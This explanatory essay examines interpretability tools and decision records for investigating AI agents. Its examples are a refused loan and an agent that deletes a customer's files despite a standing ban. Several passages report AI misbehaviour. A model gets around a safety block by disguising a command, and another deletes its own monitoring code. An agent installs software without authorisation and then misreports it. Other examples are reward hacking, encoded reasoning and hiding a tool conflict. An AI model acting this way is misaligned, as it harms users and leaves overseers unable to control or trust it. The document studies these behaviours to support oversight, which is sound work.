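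The features may also reproduce the model's numbers without working the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by removing features and measuring the effect on others. The graphs' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, good evidence that the connections are real on the whole. The predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later, so an investigator should trust a long chain of steps less than a short one.

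Reading a graph takes skilled work. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting all the tests. Anthropic says it takes a few hours of effort even for prompts of only tens of words, and a loan application is usually longer.

Each graph explains a single token and takes one to two hours, so tracing all 2,000 tokens of an agent's written reasoning would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours. It would be more sensible for a lender to trace only the word "refuse". For a thousand complaints, that would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, 10 to 20 times as long as reading the agent's reasoning in every case. If the method succeeded as often as it did for Lindsey and colleagues, about 250 of the thousand applicants would get a satisfying account.

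Researchers are trying to reduce this labour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping related features automatically, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens of a model's reasoning. But human experts still worked out the final circuits in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that process images.

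Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would probably miss important computations in a safety audit, so finding no problem is only weak evidence that there is none. Likewise, if a graph of a bank's decision shows the branch manager's note leading to "refuse", an investigator can test that link, but the note may have affected the decision even if it is missing from the graph.

### The Jacobian lens

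Gurnee and colleagues propose a faster tool, the *Jacobian lens*, which turns an activation into a list of words. It takes in the vector h that a layer passes on for one token. To build the lens, the researchers calculated how a small change in this vector would change the last layer's vectors for the same token and later ones. They averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts, which produced one table of numbers for each layer:

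J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. What remains is the general tendency of an activation to make the model produce a certain word, either immediately or later. To read a new activation, the researchers multiply it by J and then by W, the model's own table for turning vectors into token scores:

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

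Here "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities at temperature 1. For a model that is 8,192 numbers wide, J contains about 67 million numbers per layer, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each. Engineers would need to compute J only once per model version and could then apply it to any decision.

In one experiment, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model used this step, the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant". Each word has its own direction, v, in the activation. They measured how strongly each direction was present, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. If "spider" had a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 1, the new activation would be

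h′ = h − 4 × v(spider) + 4 × v(ant)

After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The swap could have changed the answer directly if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, so outsiders can try the method without access to Claude.

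The larger experiments had mixed success:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the expected new answer came first |
|---|---|
| Unspoken middle step, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Unspoken middle step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 70% each |
| Part of a probe that the lens can read | 61% |
| Rest of the probe | 28% |
| Rest of the probe, with the lens words held at their original strength | 6% |
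| A country, month, animal or number in 16 kinds of question | 40% |
| The same, at double strength | 53% |

The part of an activation that the lens can read never accounts for more than 10 per cent of its variation. However, in the rows about probes, the readable part had most of the effect on the answer even though it made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of a probe's variation.

The results in the last two rows varied widely. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model handles small numbers outside the readable part or whether the lens has the wrong directions for them. In another test, however, the lens listed the steps of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order, as 21, 42 and 49. Loan decisions depend heavily on figures, so a bank would need to resolve this uncertainty about numbers before relying on the lens.

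The basic form of the lens also finds only single-token concepts, so "debt-to-income ratio" would not appear as one item. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers.

The most serious limit for investigators is that the lens can list a word that doesn't affect how the model performs the task. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a short Spanish passage without naming its language, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though the lens had listed "Spanish" in both tasks.

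In another test, the model continued a text and broke its lines at about the right width, but the lens showed no numbers. It showed numbers only when the researchers asked a question that required the length of a line. Gurnee and colleagues call a task automatic if the model can do it without the part of the activation that the lens reads.

A bias against certain postcodes could be automatic in this sense, because a model might learn the pattern without needing a word for it. The lens could then show nothing suspicious, or a word that did not influence the refusal.

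The lens can still reveal things that a model does not write down. It listed "reward" and "bias" for a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader, and "secretly" and "trick" for one that tended to write malicious code. These results are promising, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and someone investigating a refused loan usually would not.

### Models that describe activations

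An investigator still has to interpret a list of words. Other methods train a language model to describe activations in sentences. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues train a model, called an *activation oracle*, to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle receives a layer number, one or more vectors from that layer and a question in plain language. The researchers put placeholder tokens in its prompt and add the vectors to its own activations at those tokens. They train it on tasks with known answers, such as naming the tokens before or after the one that produced an activation, and then test it on information that does not appear in the other model's input text.

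The oracle answers fluently whether or not it is right, and gives no indication of how reliable its answer is. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate that reliability. They tested four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each method, on models whose training had given them a secret word that never appeared in their output. The best method was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. For a refused loan, an investigator might list debt, income, postcode and the manager's note. But the oracle could not score a factor she had left out, which is the same problem she would face with a probe.

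Oracles can also fail to report what an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle that reported no sign of the applicant's age might have a blind spot for age.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, but nobody knows the correct description of most activations. Anthropic gets around this with *natural language autoencoders*, which consist of two models. The first turns an activation h into text, and the second uses only the text to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training rewards a close match. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes how researchers measure it, as the fraction of variance explained:

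FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

The text can be false even when the match is close. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions contain demonstrably false claims about what the original model was reading, and that these do not become rarer with training. A false detail may do little harm to the rebuilt numbers, so the first model loses little reward by including it.

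The descriptions can still provide useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic says the method helped its researchers find the training data responsible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a post on LessWrong, reports that AI agents using the method did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it. They could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

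In both cases, the researchers had something to check the descriptions against. Someone investigating a refused loan can check some claims against the applicant's file. If a description mentions her two children and the file mentions none, the description is wrong. But the investigator can't use the file to check a claim that the model treated her as unreliable. To test that, the investigator would have to change the activation or the application and see whether the model still refused the loan.

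## Whether interpretability can replace a record

If interpretability tools improve until an investigator can trust most of what they show, a lender might stop paying for records and instead have someone examine the model after each complaint. This would work only if the examiner could answer the same questions about one past decision as someone with a record designed for the purpose, with a known error rate and while the answer was still useful.

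### Questions, error rates and deadlines

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares kinds of record by whether they show five things about an agent: why it took a particular step, why it changed its plan, which evidence it used, on whose authority it acted, and what material it had seen. Some of this information is not in the model. An investigator might find from a lending agent's activations that the model treated refusing a loan as within its authority, but only the bank's files can show whether anyone had given it that authority.

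Engineers can measure the error rate of an event log by intercepting the agent's commands separately and counting the mismatches. The accuracy of interpretability tools is harder to measure. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models, edited the prompts and measured how the behaviour changed. AI agents then had to predict these changes, and those with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. This is a poor result for anyone who hopes to use such tools to learn which input mattered. It is weaker evidence about facts that never reach the transcript, which these tools have helped to uncover in audits of deliberately misaligned models.

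The score of a natural language autoencoder can't serve as an error rate, because a false description may still rebuild the activation well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) applies this to claims about what the model is doing. In its example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about words may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the score doesn't test the claim about the decision. Researchers can test such claims in other ways when the behaviour is ordinary. But they know the truth about hidden aims only in models they have trained to have them, so they have no error rate for hidden aims in other models, where an investigator most needs one.

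A court may wait a year for an explanation, but a company whose agent has just destroyed something has to decide within hours whether to switch off its other agents. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI models both as investigators of failed office tasks and as live supervisors who could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest of five models at preventing them.

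### Chalmers's thought log

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes what full success at interpretability would look like. He proposes *thought logging*, in which a second system uses the facts about an AI system's computation to produce a running list of the AI system's *propositional attitudes*. These are attitudes towards statements that can be true or false, such as beliefs, goals and credences (degrees of belief). His example is a four-line log of a chess program that has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal, and makes it.

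Chalmers would like to add *reason logging*, which links each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and *mechanism logging*, which identifies the internal parts responsible. With both, a lending agent's log might show that its 0.7 credence that an applicant would default was based on a belief about the applicant's debt, and which features represented that belief.

Most existing tools find concepts, and Chalmers explains why this isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an order to kill people or an order not to. The system's attitude to a statement matters as much as the statement itself. It may believe that lenders often refuse a certain group, or it may have that as a goal, and an applicant from the group would want to know which. Chalmers also describes probes by Feng and colleagues that go beyond single concepts. They find names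 and countries in a model's activations, pair those that belong together, and return statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". Researchers must still choose the kinds of concept in advance, and the probes don't find goals.

He also suggests a simpler *feature log*, in which a sparse autoencoder runs beside the model and lists the active features at every token. One large autoencoder he describes has 34 million features, of which about 100 are active at a time. If each active feature's index and strength together take eight bytes, the log of a 10,000-token decision would take up 8 megabytes for one layer, compared with about 164 megabytes for the raw activations of one layer of the 80-layer model.

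Chalmers accepts that a complete thought log is impossible, because anyone who believes a statement p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so the list would never end. To shorten it, he suggests logging only active attitudes, logging the most significant ones, or letting people search for those that meet some criterion. The endless list would also hide whether a model has "p or q" stored ready for use or has to derive it from p, which it may fail to do under pressure. A log that listed the same belief for both kinds of model would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

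Attitudes can be standing, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, or active, like a judgment being made now. Chalmers expects a neural network's weights to encode its standing beliefs and its activations to encode its current judgments. The weights usually outlast a decision but the activations don't, so the thought log's entries about one applicant's refusal would be the first to become unrecoverable. Someone would therefore have to run the log during the decision, or save enough information to produce it later. The log would be another kind of decision record, and it would be hard to design.

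### Objections to thought logging

Chalmers argues that we can log an AI system's beliefs and goals in a weak sense that doesn't require consciousness, understanding or a mind, though some philosophers think AI systems have no beliefs or goals because they lack these. A thermostat, for example, can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that almost all the theories of belief and desire it reviews allow language agents to have both. On one of these theories, dispositionalism, to believe or want something is to be disposed to act in certain ways across many actual and possible situations. If that is right, an investigator can't tell what an agent wanted from a snapshot of its activations alone. She would have to learn what it would do in other situations, for example by rerunning it with changed inputs.

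*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises an older problem from the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit everything an interpreter knows about an agent. An agent that deletes a folder may believe the files are spare copies and want to free space, or believe they are the only copies and want to destroy them. A rerun with the files clearly marked as the only copies might distinguish these interpretations, but according to the abstract, some rival interpretations might survive every such test. The log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. Chalmers also expects gaps in theories based on how a system uses a state, and he notes that philosophers increasingly combine them with theories based on the information the state carries. An investigator can tolerate some of this uncertainty. If two interpretations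 predict the same behaviour under every safeguard a company might add, the choice between them won't affect the repair, though it may affect whom people blame.

Another objection is that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Two copies of an agent could have identical activations while one works on a test server and the other on a customer's. Both would represent "the old files", but only one would be about to destroy anything of value. Chalmers suggests giving the logging system facts about the surroundings, or restricting the log to what depends only on the inside of the model. Someone investigating a real loss needs the facts about the surroundings, which have to come from an event log.

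### Why the tools need something stored

Interpretability tools need saved activations or the means to run the computation again, whatever form the log takes. On this argument, they can't supply a missing record, though they can make an existing one readable.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how fast it disappears. Activations and key-value states disappear first, and the paper calls recovering them "largely aspirational" unless engineers installed the means to capture them before the incident. The full text that the model received goes next, usually when the request ends, unless the software saves it. Weights and training data last longest, but the developer normally holds them, so the people harmed can rarely examine the evidence most likely to reveal the cause.

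They also want *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between a model's behaviour and the version, settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. Without this link, an outside investigator can't be sure she is examining the right model.

The reading tool must also match the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers train the part that writes the descriptions on one model, while an auditor will more often receive a fine-tuned copy. Training a new tool for each copy would cost more than the audit. A bank that replaces its model may therefore need to archive the old reading tool with the old weights, or test whether a tool made for another version still works.

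### How far general knowledge can go

An investigator who understands a model well enough may be able to explain a decision without a record of the computation. Suppose the bank has kept only the loan network's weights and the refusal, and the applicant's papers prove that her income was 0.6 and her debt 0.5. Since the network approves only debts below four-fifths of income, the investigator can explain the refusal completely. If the papers instead showed a debt of 0.4, the investigator could infer that the program must have received a wrong figure, but not which figure was wrong or who supplied it.

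Anthropic traced the foreign-language replies of early versions of its language model Claude Opus 4.6 to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. It could therefore give a likely explanation to a user who had received a reply in Russian, even if nobody had saved the conversation. Researchers can also search a model's weights years later. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues found the part of the model GPT-J most responsible for placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, although it didn't name the tower when asked what stood in Rome.

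This objection defeats the claim that an unrecorded decision can never be explained. But the loan example works because the rule is simple and the applicant kept the inputs. With a complicated model, general knowledge usually gives only the odds of each possible cause. Suppose researchers know that 80 per cent of an agent's wrongful deletions come from confusing one folder with another, and 20 per cent from instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file. The developer can use those figures to decide what to repair first, but a customer whose files were deleted can't use them to find out whether she was the victim of a mistake or a crime.

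A short list of the files the agent had opened could change the odds sharply. If the agent had opened a file with hidden instructions in every attack but in only 5 per cent of the mix-ups, finding such a file on the list raises the probability of an attack from 20 to about 83 per cent:

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83

If the list contains no such file, the probability falls to zero. Better knowledge of the model can therefore reduce how much a company has to store about each decision, but determining which explanation applies still requires a fact about the individual case.

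### An agent that deletes a customer's files

Suppose a company uses an agent to manage its customers' storage, with standing instructions not to delete customer data without asking. The agent is asked to free space on a full server. It reads a note in which an employee says that everything in a certain folder has a copy elsewhere, and it deletes the folder. The note was out of date, and a customer loses 4,000 files.

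The company wants to know what the agent did, which input mattered, whether it would do the same again, and whether it represented the deletion as forbidden. The last answer affects the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape supervision, it would get around the filter. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigations of this kind, argues that the action alone can't show whether the model was confused or meant to escape.

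The answers depend on what the company kept:

| What the company kept | What did it do? | Which input mattered? | Did it represent the deletion as forbidden? | Would it do it again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Partly known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outcome only, with interpretability | Partly known | Guess from general habits | Guess from general habits | Guess from general habits |
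| Replay record | Known | Testable | Weak evidence | Measurable |
| Replay record, with interpretability | Known | Testable, perhaps with the mechanism | Evidence from similar runs | Measurable |
| Written reasoning as well | Known | Testable | Strong evidence if the agent wrote it down | Measurable |
| Written reasoning as well, with interpretability | Known | Testable, perhaps with the mechanism | Evidence about the original run | Measurable |
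| Activations as well | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Activations as well, with interpretability | No change | Slightly firmer | Slightly firmer | No change |

If investigators have only the outcome, they can compare the server with a backup and list the missing files, but they may not know whether the agent, an employee or another program removed them. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for a record. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without authorisation and later gave different accounts of the event depending on how people questioned it. It described the installation once as an unfinished task and once as a breach of policy.

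Suppose instead that the company kept a replay record with the text the agent received, its commands, the results of its tool calls, the model version and the settings, but not its reasoning. The server used ordinary software, so repeated runs can differ. Investigators restore a copy of the server to its state before the deletion and let the agent continue from there. Canale and Soulis use this procedure in a simulated online shop. Their software repeats every recorded action, checks that each result matches the original exactly, replaces one action, and lets the agent carry on. They then calculate

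causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

The subtraction is needed because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without help. On 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from on their own, the best of 13 models achieved a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a repair can work even if it is not made where the trouble began.

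The company can test the effect of the note with the same comparison. If the agent deletes the folder in 62 of 100 runs with the note and in 4 of 100 without it, the note raises the deletion rate by 58 percentage points. The rate with the note also shows how likely the agent is to delete the folder again in the same situation. A real server is harder to restore than a simulated shop, because other people and programs keep changing it.

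Investigators learn less about the ban from reruns. If they replace it with express permission and deletions rise from 62 to 95, they know that the ban had some influence on the agent, but not whether the agent judged that this particular deletion broke the rule. Interpretability adds evidence about that judgement. Suppose a tool finds signs of a broken rule before the delete command in 45 of the 62 repeated deletions. If the tool is right and the original run resembled the repeats, there is about a 73 per cent chance that the original contained the same signs.

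If the company also stored the written reasoning, it might find the sentence "I should ask first, but the disk is nearly full", which would be strong evidence that the agent had taken the ban into account. "These are copies, so the rule doesn't apply" is harder to interpret, because the agent may have made an honest mistake or a convenient excuse. Anthropic found the second pattern when it investigated security incidents involving its own models, in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was working on the real internet.

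With the reasoning saved, investigators can feed the original text back through the model and recover its activations almost exactly. They can then check when signs of the ban appear. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, researchers rigged a calculating tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Similarly, if signs of a broken rule appeared only after the delete command, they would be weak evidence that the model broke the rule deliberately.

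Anthropic makes a stronger claim about Claude Mythos 5. Its system card says that the model sometimes takes destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. In the case of the files, an active concept such as "forbidden" would not be enough to show such awareness, because the model has to represent the ban in its standing instructions just to read them. Investigators would need to suppress the concept, or replace it with "allowed", and see whether the agent deleted the folder more often.

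Stored activations add little to a replay record and the reasoning text, except that investigators can check the recomputed activations against them. If the company has lost the weights, investigators might still be able to interpret the stored activations with a surviving reading tool, but they could not intervene on the model or measure how often it would repeat the deletion.

### When a record and an interpretation disagree

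Records can expose false interpretations. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Many failed to notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers could detect this only because they had recorded the original choice. A saved conversation lets investigators check a description of the agent's activations in the same way.

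Interpretability can also expose a misleading record. After a safety mechanism blocked one of its commands, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the command. According to an extract from the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during this and similar episodes, even where the model's output and reasoning left its awareness unclear. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) recovered much of the plain English from the activations of a model that wrote its reasoning in an encoded form.

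Suppose the storage agent wrote that the files were copies, but a tool indicates that it represented them as the only versions. The written reasoning may be unfaithful, or the tool may be wrong. Both may also be right if the agent doubted the note at first and later accepted it. Investigators can check earlier tokens for that doubt, then change the representation and see whether the agent still deletes the folder.

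How seriously investigators should take a single warning depends on the tool's error rate and on their other evidence. Suppose a tool flags 80 per cent of deliberate violations and 5 per cent of honest mistakes. Among 1,000 deletions, of which 10 were deliberate, it would flag 8 deliberate ones and about 50 mistakes, so about one flag in seven would be correct. If the investigators already had reason to put the chance of a deliberate violation at 20 per cent, the same flag would raise it to 80 per cent.

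Agreement can also mislead them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* mentions the usual objection that a tool may only reword the text the model is processing. The tool's description would then match the written reasoning without being independent evidence for it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) finds a related problem in the two halves of a natural language autoencoder, which can develop a private code because they learn together. It tests for this by giving the description to a separately trained model and checking whether that model can also rebuild the activation. For the deleted files, a command log that the agent could not alter would be a better check on the tool than the agent's own reasoning, although it could confirm only what the agent did, not why.
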